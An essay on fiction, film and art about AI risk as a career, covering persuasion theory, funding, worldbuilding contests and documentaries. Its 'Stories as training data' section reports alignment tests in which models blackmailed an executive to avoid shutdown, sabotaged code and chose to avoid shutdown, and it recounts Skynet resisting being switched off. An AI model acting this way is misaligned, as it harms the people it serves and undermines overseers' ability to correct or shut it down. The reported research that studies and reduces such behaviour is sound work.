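# Fiction, film and art about AI risk as a career and a contribution

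## The case for telling stories about AI risk

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction. The harm could come from people misusing a system for destructive ends, from accidents, or from systems that pursue aims nobody intended. An AI system is usually called misaligned when what it aims at or does differs from what its makers or users want. How much this matters depends on how capable the system is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People might be unable to correct or stop a misaligned superintelligence.

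Some writers, filmmakers and artists make work about AI risk because they hope it will help the world handle the dangers. They make feature films, series, novels, short stories, online videos and visual art. Some do worldbuilding, which means inventing a detailed, coherent world in which many stories can be set. This hope depends on a theory of change, an account of the steps by which a piece of work should lead to a better outcome.

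Elizabeth Cox made one of the clearer cases for telling stories about AI risk in a November 2024 interview with Keiran Harris. It was episode 208 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Cox had written and edited scripts for more than 200 educational videos at TED-Ed, then founded the production company Should We Studio and made *Ada*, a five-part animated series about future technologies and policies.

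### From weird to acceptable

Laid out in order, Cox's argument runs like this:

1. Many issues that will shape the future sound weird, off-putting and futuristic now. Almost by definition they lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas and policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss.
2. Stories put those issues in front of large audiences, again and again, until they are familiar.
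3. People reject familiar ideas less readily than strange ones, so the Overton window widens.
4. Politicians can then take the issue up without looking eccentric, and policy can follow.

Cox's best example of the whole chain is a work of non-fiction, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962). It described how pesticides harmed birds and people at a time when the US Department of Agriculture was enthusiastic about the chemicals. Cox credits the book with leading "pretty directly" to the Environmental Protection Agency, which began work under President Nixon. The example illustrates her argument well but is weak evidence for it, because eight years and a great deal of other activism separate the book from the agency, and anyone who looks back for influential books will find the ones that worked. The move from acceptance to policy is also the weakest step in the argument, since wider acceptance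 of an idea makes a law possible but doesn't cause it.

The claims about familiarity have more research behind them, mainly on the mere-exposure effect, which is people's tendency to like a thing more after meeting it repeatedly. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed volunteers nonsense words, Chinese characters and other unfamiliar items, some more often than others. The volunteers rated the ones they had seen before more favourably, though they had learned nothing else about them. One explanation is that new things make people wary, and the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. Another is that familiar things take less mental effort, which people find pleasant.

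Exposure has a real but modest effect on liking. Across 208 experiments, the correlation between the two is 0.26, so exposure accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in liking. The effect usually peaks within 10 to 20 showings, after which people can get bored and like the thing less. People who dislike something at first may come to dislike it more.

Cox thinks this literature makes what she calls "deweirding" a credible mechanism. In Clearer Thinking's *A story can change the world* (2025), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, she said more flatly that repetition makes people more likely to accept even a totally novel idea. But coming to like a Chinese character is very different from accepting that AI could kill everyone, and one of her own examples doesn't fit the principle. She mentions research in which films that portray stalking negatively lead viewers to judge real stalking more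 harshly. Exposure alone should have made viewers more accepting of stalking, so the change came from how the films portrayed it.

The evidence supports two claims, that repetition makes a thing less strange and that the way it is shown changes how people judge it. A story about AI risk needs both. The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have met before, may be a closer laboratory parallel. It fits Cox's purpose better than liking does, but it also works for false statements. Exposure doesn't always help. Cox told Greenberg that scare tactics in climate stories make audiences shut down.

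### One hit in a hundred

Cox and Harris discussed two ways a story could matter. It could have a very small effect on a very large number of people, as Harris thinks Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* did, or a large effect on one powerful person, as when President Reagan watched the nuclear-war drama *The Day After*. Cox also cited President Nixon, who she said began to take biological weapons seriously after reading Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*. She mentioned technology founders who credit science fiction with their ideas, but said she is somewhat sceptical of such claims because people are unreliable judges of what influenced them.

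Both routes make the work hits-based, meaning that most attempts achieve little and a few large successes have to justify them all. Tiny effects add up only across a huge audience, and few works find one. The other route depends on a powerful person, such as a president, seeing the work, and a filmmaker can't arrange that. Harris compared the field to a venture capital firm that backs 100 companies and profits from the few that succeed. He suggested that perhaps one story in 100 has a big impact and justifies the rest.

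Whether it pays off depends on a number nobody knows. As an invented example, suppose a funder backs 100 projects at $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. Ninety-nine achieve nothing and one is a hit. The value of the hit is the amount the funder would be willing to pay for the same reduction in AI risk by other means.

| Guessed value of the hit | Average value per project | Value per dollar spent |
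|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | $0.10 |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $1 |
| $200 million | $2 million | $10 |

The same 100 projects can look like a waste of money or the best grant in the portfolio, depending on how much the funder guesses a hit is worth. To break even, a hit must be worth the cost of a project divided by its chance of being a hit. For a $200,000 project with a 1 in 100 chance, that is $20 million. The chance is also a guess, and at 1 in 500 the break-even value rises to $100 million.

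Luck also matters. If each project has an independent 1% chance of becoming a hit, 100 projects will produce no hits about 37% of the time. A wealthy funder can accept that risk, but a writer who finishes five such projects in a career has about a 95% chance of never having a hit, and has to be content with having contributed to the overall number of attempts.

As Cox suggests, if strange ideas need many exposures, a work that isn't a hit still contributes a few, and its writer is "moving the needle" along with others. This is fair, though a film that hardly anyone watches adds very few. The argument also lowers the value of a hit, since part of its success is due to the works that prepared its audience.

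### What Cox concedes

Harris asked Cox whether a film or series had ever reversed one of her strong opinions. She couldn't think of one, and neither could he. She doubts that any medium does this often, because people who disagree deeply tend to start from different facts. She thinks stories do better when the audience has no settled opinion yet.

She also admits that the evidence is "kind of thin on the ground". The psychology studies are imperfect and may not replicate. Filmmakers usually can't see how many people watched their work on a streaming service. While preparing funding proposals, she looked for research on which kinds of storytelling work best, but the studies she found were too specific to be useful.

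Cox and Harris also have a personal motive for accepting this argument, since Cox's dream job is making cartoons and Harris's is writing for the screen. Both agreed that they should be suspicious of an argument that tells them to do what they already want. Cox had planned to become a doctor, but when she came across effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, she seized on its point that one more doctor makes little difference. Her defence is that relatives and neighbours question creative careers far more than medicine, so people who choose them have had to examine their reasons. That may be true, but the relatives are asking whether the work will pay enough to live on. Having an answer for them does little to show that an animated series lowers AI risk, and the best judge of a proposal is probably someone who has no wish to write it.

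### Ideas and intuitions

Another argument for telling stories doesn't depend on changing public opinion. In the online post *AI Fables*, a fiction writer who uses the name Bard distinguishes between conveying an idea and conveying an intuition. People spend their lives modelling other people, so they tend to imagine an AI as a person. Someone can read in an essay that AI systems may think in alien ways, agree, and go straight back to picturing a clever human in a box. A story can show characters confronting such an AI and let the reader feel their predictions fail.

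Bard wants fiction to carry small ideas rather than bottom lines such as "Alignment research is great", partly from a dislike of propaganda. One small idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that many of the same things, such as resources or staying switched on, would be useful to systems with very different goals. Readers who have absorbed a few such ideas can reach their own conclusions. Damon Sasi, who helped develop the post, added in the comments that characters can also show readers how to live with a world-threatening problem that most people around them ignore.

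This seems a better reason to choose fiction over an essay than familiarity does, since news reports and lectures can also make an idea familiar. But it conflicts with Cox's approach. She looks for the universally relatable element in any subject, whereas an alien mind is interesting here because it isn't relatable. Keeping the viewpoint human partly resolves this conflict. A vivid intuition may also be false, and the post offers an argument but no test of whether readers come away understanding AI better.

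### The public in 2026

Cox's argument starts from ideas that are too weird to discuss. By late 2026, AI risk was no longer a good example of such an idea, at least in the United States. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that result alongside five other surveys with random samples, and in all five more people viewed AI negatively than positively. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) covers another September poll with a similar finding.

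The survival question does suggest the idea to people, so someone who never thinks about extinction can still answer "somewhat concerned". But the Overton window is about whether people treat a worry as reasonable when somebody raises it, and most now do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes loss of control over AI as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, with leaders of AI companies themselves calling for a slowdown.

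Recent films and videos can't explain much of the broader unease. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center (2026). It jumped to 52% in 2023, as chatbots came into wide use, and was 52% again in 2026. Older fiction may have made people more receptive to these worries, but the figures can neither confirm nor rule that out. In *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, Wilkins (2026) notes that familiarity with AI and hostility to it have grown together. That looks more like the stalking films than the Chinese characters, since the context in which people encounter something matters more than how often they encounter it.

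Hearing once more only that AI could be dangerous, then, probably does little for an American audience. Familiarity may still help in other countries, or with stranger questions. Harris's example was the welfare of digital minds, which he thought almost nobody would care about.

Helping people understand AI risk is a more promising aim. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% more about autonomous AI agents. Misuse is part of AI risk, but these figures don't show how many people could explain why a system would pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that on some questions around a fifth of respondents answer "not sure". Concern is broad but shallow, so the small ideas in *AI Fables* could add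 to people's understanding.

Most Americans already support stronger AI regulation. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% in the same poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. President Trump, meanwhile, has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. This is a weak point in Cox's argument, because the public accepts the idea and still thinks the policy is missing. If a few decision-makers are now the obstacle, a story that reaches one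 of them could be worth more than one that makes another million viewers mildly worried.

People disagree about the remedy. Quinnipiac found that 30% would stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% would slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing over stopping. A story could show what living through each choice might be like, though it is poorly suited to comparing regulatory designs. Stories may also have little time to reach people before their views harden. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Cox says climate change went through a partisan phase on its way to becoming ubiquitous. If AI does the same, storytellers will face entrenched views, which she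 says they rarely shift.

Recruitment depends least on changing public opinion, because a handful of the right viewers is enough. Cox is an example herself. *World of Tomorrow*, a short animated film from 2015 with stick-figure characters, got her thinking about the ethics of new technology. A few years later she made a TED-Ed video on the obstacles to copying a human brain into a computer, and in early 2020 she read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. She started her studio only after that, so the film began a process that took about five years and needed other works as well. She and Harris supposed that the people who made the film didn't know it had influenced her.

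## What the story should say, and how it can mislead

The short film *World of Tomorrow* got Elizabeth Cox thinking about new technology. She told 80,000 Hours that she came away arguing with it in her head, unsure how much of it she agreed with. A writer who hopes to reduce AI risk has to decide early on whether to aim for that effect or for a more pointed message. The writer can warn that AI may go badly wrong, show a future in which it went well, or pose a question and leave the audience to think about it.

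The case for a warning is that people rarely guard against a danger they can't picture, and that disasters make good drama. The case for hope is that people also need something to aim for, and that fear without a remedy may only make them look away. An open question suits a writer who is unsure of the answer, or an audience that dislikes being told what to think.

In her series *Ada*, Cox mostly asks questions. The heroine, a recent graduate with a dull job as a library assistant, spends her imaginary life exploring how new technologies could shape the future, according to Bubbleblabber's *All Episodes Of ‘Ada’ debuts on TED-Ed* (2025). Cox thinks a story can be openly educational as long as it doesn't moralise. Keiran Harris noted that in the episode on kidney donation, she took pains not to condemn viewers who don't donate one. But a story built on questions can still mislead its audience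 without stating anything false, if it treats two answers as equally likely when the evidence favours one.

### A good future by 2045

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers and benefits of powerful technologies, held a Worldbuilding Contest that asked teams to design a plausible world in which AGI exists and life is good. In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the organisers complained that mainstream media concentrate on dystopias, and argued that nobody can steer a technology towards a good future without some idea of what one would look like. They also wanted policy ideas, new collaborators and better ways to talk about risk.

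The organisers argued that frightening films, by picturing disaster vividly, make people react to the possibility of harm and ignore its probability, so they may end up opposing the technology altogether. Whether that is a bad result depends on the technology. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will see opposition as the right response. The Future of Life Institute has itself become more willing to encourage opposition. Its *Worldbuilding competition* now promotes a statement against unsafe superintelligence next to the account of the contest.

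Every world had to follow the same rules. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. AI is changing one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not dystopian.

Each entry had four parts:

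- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic, such as a change in GDP, for every year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045
- short answers to set questions, including how AGI stayed under control and how the world avoided an AI arms race
- an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media

The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. Judges picked 20 finalists, and the public was to have a month to comment before the final ranking. First prize was $20,000. There were also two prizes of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, plus up to five discretionary prizes of as much as $2,000 each. Those add up to $70,000 at most, but the institute paid teams more, doubling the prize for a team of five, and advertised a total of up to $100,000.

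The worlds varied a lot. *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, by contestant Jackson Wagner, describes one in which a superintelligent AI designs a fungus to live inside people and improve their health and intelligence. In Wagner's own world, governments make wiser decisions with the help of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" replacing today's political divisions.

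Seven researchers at the University of Cambridge won a second prize for "Core Central", a world that the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls "Meraki" in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). A supercomputer under Antarctica hosts Core Central, an AI that directs a network of continental and regional systems called Cores. The Cores are too alien for people to deal with directly, so friendlier AIs called Avatars work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. A United Nations agency checks that Core Central takes account of values from many cultures. The team attributes the happy outcome to a vast increase, from the late 2020s, in funding for work on preventing misalignment.

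In 2023 the Future of Life Institute followed the contest with a podcast, *Imagine a World*, in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of eight winning worlds. The episode on Core Central is about whether a single AI system could take the world beyond nation states, and whether anyone should want that. The institute made clear that it didn't endorse the ideas.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this changed how people think about AI. The Future of Life Institute published counts of entrants to its worldbuilding contest, which show interest but not effect. The evidence that worldbuilding gives ideas to the people who do it is slightly better. In the institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre recalled a similar exercise it ran for 40 or 50 people in 2019. Participants came up with AI assistants that have a legal duty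 to serve their user's interests, as a lawyer serves a client's, and he said the idea led to two published papers. This is an organiser's own account, and the benefit came from taking part, not from reading the results.

Some readers objected to the rules as soon as the institute announced them. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no story could both follow the rules and be plausible. The reader also feared that such stories would "actively communicate wrong assumptions". An organiser replied that the team had wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and had deliberately kept most of the world as it was. Aguirre acknowledged the tension on the podcast and said resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

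Assuming a good outcome can be reasonable. Planners often start from a goal and work backwards, and Yelizarova pointed out that a detailed hopeful world needs answers to some of today's hardest problems. But an entrant who knows that catastrophe can't happen never has to ask what follows if a safeguard fails. The rules allowed fewer than 250 words to explain how AGI stayed safe. In Core Central, an AI system created the agency that checks on Core Central, and some of the agency's inspectors are AIs. Someone thinking about risk would start by questioning that arrangement, and would also ask how the extra funding solved the problem. One finalist added an appendix that examined its own proposals more harshly. The contest would have been a much better exercise in thinking about risk if it had included a second round in which teams attacked one another's worlds.

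### Terminators and boring apocalypses

Writers who choose to warn about AI have to deal with *The Terminator*. The film and its sequels gave the public its standard picture of dangerous AI, a metal skeleton with red eyes and a gun. Many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison because it makes the subject, and anyone who raises it, look silly. They also dislike it because it suggests that the danger is robots that hate people. Their concern is capable systems with the wrong aims, which could do great harm through an internet connection, without malice or a body.

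Defenders of the films reply that the plot is more accurate than its reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2*, the US military gives a computer system called Skynet control of its strategic defences. Skynet learns very quickly, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. It resists shutdown, as instrumental convergence would predict, even though nobody built it to hate anyone. People also gave it the power to do harm before they understood it, which is a reasonable thing to worry about.

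The reply works for the backstory but not for most of what the films show, which is a long war that humans have a chance of winning, with soldiers, explosions and time travel. An AI much more capable than people would have little reason to fight that way. A writer can therefore borrow the sequence in which people hand over control, notice a problem and find that they can't take control back, and leave out the war with robots. Silliness is probably a smaller obstacle than it was, now that most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI and human survival.

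Cox moved further away from Skynet-style stories in *Ada*, whose AI episode presents a "boring apocalypse" for semi-informed sceptics, people who have heard that AI might be dangerous but think the idea far-fetched. They have already rejected the robot war, so another one would only confirm their view. An undramatic disaster is harder to laugh at and gives them more substance to argue with.

Boring events are hard to make memorable, but animation helps. Cox says it can carry dense information without feeling dense, particularly when the pictures add their own jokes and metaphors instead of repeating the words. A viewer who sees only a gradual disaster may also conclude that there will be plenty of time to react, which could be as wrong as expecting a robot army. A writer can address this by having a character miss the last chance to intervene.

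### *The AI Doc* and the charge of hype

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) shows how hard it is to warn people without exaggerating. The documentary, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance film festival in January. Roher, who is about to become a father, has picked up the idea that AI may lead to terrible things and interviews experts to find out how frightened he should be.

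*A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) divides Roher's interviews into four groups. Roher begins with people who expect catastrophe, and they convince him. His wife tells him she needs him to find hope, so he talks to enthusiasts. He then looks for people who can help him find a way between the two extremes. Finally, he decides that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power and interviews them as well.

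Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims made for AI, appears in the film. She and Decca Muldowney call it a vehicle for "hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise are both promoting an imaginary technology of enormous power, and that Roher lets both groups talk without checking what they say. One speaker claims that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe, much as a language model learns that a full stop ends a sentence. Bender and Muldowney prefer Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary from the same festival that covers the history of AI, its environmental damage and the exploited workers behind it. Bender gave an interview for that film too.

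The complaint about unchallenged claims is a good one, whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe. If the director reacts to every claim with the same amazement, viewers can't tell an expert's considered estimate from fanciful speculation. Muldowney and Bender also noticed that many clips in the third group come from interviews the audience has already seen. If so, the editing created part of the film's middle ground. Moving from despair to hope and then to something in between makes a satisfying story, but it also suggests that the truth lies halfway, which may not be true.

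Their other charge, that the danger belongs to an imaginary technology, is weaker. Optimists and pessimists agree that AI will be powerful, but their agreement doesn't make them wrong. Some of the behaviour that worries the pessimists, though far short of causing human extinction, has also appeared in tests of existing systems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents.

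Roher doesn't claim to be detached. "I'm really scared," he said on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October. Tristan Harris, who appears in the film, gave a reason for spreading the fear. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology. He compares AI development to an arms race, and thinks the race will change once the competitors are more afraid that everyone will lose than that a rival will win. If he is right, alarm is useful provided it reaches the people in the race. A frightened public would have to act through politicians or customers.

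The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) describes the film's streaming release as a huge opportunity to speed up public understanding of AI. Hundreds of millions of people can now watch the film at home, though that figure does not show how many have. For those who do, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, seven principles for laws, product design and social norms, and a movement to join. These are sensible additions if Cox is right about scare tactics, but they come from an organisation whose three co-founders are in the film, and they do not correct a claim that the film left unchallenged.

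### Stories as training data

Stories about AI may influence language models as well as people. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which includes science fiction and debates about AI risk. In post-training, they then turn it into a helpful assistant. The worry is that a model in the role of an AI will do what AIs do in the text it learned from, where they often lie, seize power and resist being switched off. If that is right, people who write warnings about AI are helping to bring about what they fear.

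The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers ran tests in which a model learned from a fictional company's emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. The researchers wrote in *Agentic misalignment* that they had deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal, and that they knew of no such case in real use.

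In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic published an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think post-training hadn't prepared Claude for this kind of situation because most of it was ordinary chat. In their view, Claude therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. The press was less careful. The Next Web's headline, for example, was *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

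The researchers had some evidence that Claude was falling back on its pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also tried to change the model's expectations with new stories, written by a model, about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios. Training on 14 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents made misbehaviour 1.3 to 3 times rarer than the documents alone did.

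So stories of well-behaved AIs helped. The researchers didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail, so the claim about where the behaviour came from is an inference. The stories also don't account for all of the later improvement. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, but the company had changed much else in the training. For example, it trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. In another experiment, training on a small set of conversations, none of them fiction, in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour to around 1%.

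In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the cause. They trained small models from scratch on the same general web text and varied only the material about AI. Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers based their extra documents on only some of the questions, to see whether the effect would spread to the others.

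| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI affects how a model behaves, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions. But adding examples of AI behaving badly had much less effect than adding good examples, and the harm didn't spread to the other questions. After post-training, the model given extra bad examples behaved better than the unmodified model, perhaps because behaviour a model can already recognise is easier to train away. But some models given the bad examples only late in pretraining still behaved worse after post-training.

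None of this evidence isolates the effect of fiction. The text that Tice and colleagues removed included news and safety research as well as novels, and the documents they added ranged from lecture transcripts to film plots. Their results with stories alone were disappointing. One set of stories, which rewrote public-domain books such as *Huckleberry Finn* to give the characters a steadfast AI companion, had far less effect than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that too much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic got better results with larger models and with stories that narrated the AI's reasons and state of mind, though its researchers aren't sure which features mattered.

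One more book about a murderous AI will make almost no difference to how models behave, which should reassure most writers. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, or roughly 40,000 novels, to raise misaligned choices by six percentage points. A developer who is worried about such books can also counter them cheaply. Anthropic's first set of helpful stories was only about 100 novels long, and a model wrote it. A famous work is a partial exception, because reviews, summaries and jokes repeat its plot all over the internet. Tice and colleagues gave HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of what their filter was meant to remove.

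The possible effect on models is therefore a poor reason to abandon a warning that would do people some good. A writer who wants to be careful can still include an AI that considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it, and show its reasons. Many of the most effective documents in the pretraining experiment followed this pattern. The story doesn't need a happy ending, because another AI or the people in charge can still cause the disaster.

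## Getting into the work and getting it seen

A story about AI risk can only influence people if it reaches them, and many projects never do. A television script may never become a pilot, a pilot may never become a series, and a network may decide not to release a series it has already paid for. Cox told 80,000 Hours that almost everyone on her team had worked on a finished film or show that never came out.

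She thinks this is the main drawback of big-budget drama. A maker who needs that much money usually has to give up the rights to get it. The new owners want a profit and can shelve the work for reasons unrelated to its quality or message. Harris is more attracted to the gamble. He has written a pilot and a ten-episode outline for *Bequest*, a dark drama about people who start an organisation to give away money as effectively as possible. A show like that will probably never get made, but it could reach an enormous audience if it did. Cox replied that the industry isn't a meritocracy, so making a show as good as possible isn't a reliable way to get it picked up.

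### Choosing a form

A novel is a much cheaper experiment than a film or series, since it takes little more than one person's time. Friends can read the finished book even if no publisher wants it. Literary agents also consider manuscripts from strangers, including those in other countries. Film and television have almost no equivalent, though Cox mentions one exception, the Black List, a service that puts unproduced screenplays in front of the industry. But a book usually has to become a film or series before it becomes part of the culture, so a successful novelist may still end up dealing with a studio.

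Animation is expensive for a small company, but far cheaper than live action with visual effects for showing an invented world. It is also slow to make, which is a problem when the subject changes as fast as AI. Some distributors assume that a cartoon is either for children or full of crude jokes. A live-action short can cost much less if it consists mainly of people talking in a room, as the contest-winning *Writing Doom* does.

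Budgets vary widely. The BFI, which supports British film with National Lottery money, has made awards for animated projects of up to 15 minutes. For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch asked people who run online channels what they had spent. Salaba's *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment* sets out a budget for a film about people handing more and more decisions to AI.

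| Form | Example of cost | Who usually controls it | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel or short story | The writer's time | The writer | Nobody publishes it, or few people read it |
| Animated short | Up to £120,000 from the BFI | The maker, if a grant pays | Few people find it |
| Online video | $126,000 for one video from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours | The creator | The platform doesn't recommend it |
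| Independent feature film | $2 million to make and $3 million to $5 million to promote and distribute | The producer and investors | The money or the distribution falls through |
| Prestige television | Usually millions of dollars an episode | The network | The network never makes or releases it |

Online video can look cheaper than it is, because creators often leave out their own time. Drew Spartz put the cost of everything on his channel, AI Species, at $200,000, half of which was a year of his own work. Staff time made up about $75,000 of the cost of the AI in Context video. A beginner with a phone can spend almost nothing, but won't get the same result.

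### How *Ada* got made

Cox was unusually lucky to have enough money for a whole series. Some of her advisers advised her to spend it on pitching shows until a distributor bought one. Others told her to make *Ada* herself, keep creative control and look for a distributor afterwards, and she did. Her greatest fear is making something that nobody sees, and making the series before finding a distributor carried that risk. But no network could shelve a series she owned, and she could still have put it online if every distributor had turned it down.

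She also had some evidence that the format worked. At TED-Ed she had struggled to interest people in media literacy until she came up with *The Demon of Reason*, in which a demon travels through history correcting bad arguments. It got two or three times as many views as her earlier attempts, so she built *Ada* around a character who could also act as a host.

Each episode went through roughly these steps:

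1. Cox settled the script and recorded the actors, often rewriting lines during the first episode's session.
2. Artists drew a storyboard, a sketch of every shot, and the team set it to the recording to check the timing.
3. Animators did a rough version, called blocking, that showed where the characters and camera would be.
4. They then animated the characters in full. A 3D character is a digital sculpture with a skeleton inside it, called a rig, which the animators move using on-screen controls.
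5. Software turned the 3D models into finished images, which is called rendering, and the team combined them with painted backgrounds and effects, which is called compositing.
6. Sound designers and musicians finished the episode.

Every second of animation is expensive, and animators can't shoot spare footage and fix problems in the edit as live-action directors can, so the team tried to catch mistakes at the sketch stage. They had eight or nine weeks to animate each episode, with a higher daily quota than any of the animators had worked to before. Cox often worked on three episodes at once. Davis reports in *Elizabeth Cox Confronts the Weird, Wacky, and Wild of STEM in ‘Ada’* (2024) that the studio had a regular project staff of about 12 and needed another 25 to 30 people for the series.

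The team originally planned to use 3D characters in the library where Ada works and hand-drawn ones in the futures she imagines. Cox says the decision to draw by hand came from everyone's love of the craft. By the end of the first episode, production was far behind schedule and over budget, so the team switched to 3D for both. They had to design and rig new characters while the work continued, and Cox knew the switch had worked only when the third episode was mostly finished and coming in slightly under budget. Anyone planning a series would do well to finish one minute of it first and use that to estimate the cost of the rest.

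Each episode runs about 11 minutes, so two fill a half-hour television slot. Cox also thinks the length suits YouTube, whose recommendations favor videos with a high total watch time and a high share of viewers who reach the end. Shorter episodes couldn't have covered the subjects properly, and longer ones would have meant making fewer episodes.

TED-Ed released the series free on its YouTube channel, one episode a week. The first came out on 30 January 2025, according to TheTVDB's *How to survive the apocalypse* (2025), and the last on 27 February, according to TheTVDB's *Which species would you get rid of?* (2025). Cox hadn't made *Ada* for her old employer, but TED-Ed already had an audience. A new channel would have had to find one, and a series can easily get lost on Netflix. The AI episode, "Biblionimus Maximus", went out under the plainer title *Can we actually control superintelligent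 AI?*

*From the Apocalypse to Organ Sales*, an article by Chaos, which makes the studio's rendering software, cites TED-Ed's more than 21 million subscribers as the audience but gives no viewing figures for *Ada*. It reports that viewers asked for more. Cox said she would love to make more and longer episodes, but she announced none. *Ada* had won best animated series at two festivals before its release.

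### Borrowing an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, got far more views on other people's channels than on its own. The videos on its YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science series *SciShow* got 1.8 million. Views are a poor measure of influence, but a gap that large suggests that newcomers should plan how people will find their work before they make it.

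A video's title also affects how many people watch it. Spartz said that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but a title like that gives viewers the most lurid part of a contrived test before any of the context. Creators who depend on YouTube will be under constant pressure to use such titles.

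### Grants, contests and fellowships in late 2026

The most obvious place to apply in December 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, whose application form is still up. It pays people to make content about AI risk and prefers creators who have a following and will cover the subject regularly. By April it had funded 30 projects, and its form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Reviews are taking longer than usual, and recipients must disclose the funding. Its examples of what it might fund are explainers, news, newsletters and podcasts, but not fiction. Since September, though, its priorities have included showing how people might lose control of advanced AI, which a story could do well.

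Writers and filmmakers can also post a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support. Each project sets a minimum, and donors get their money back if it falls short. Results vary widely:

- Salaba raised $100,000 to develop a script and production plan, half of what he had hoped for.
- *Making God*, a documentary about AI risk, raised $205,094, according to Longterm Wiki.
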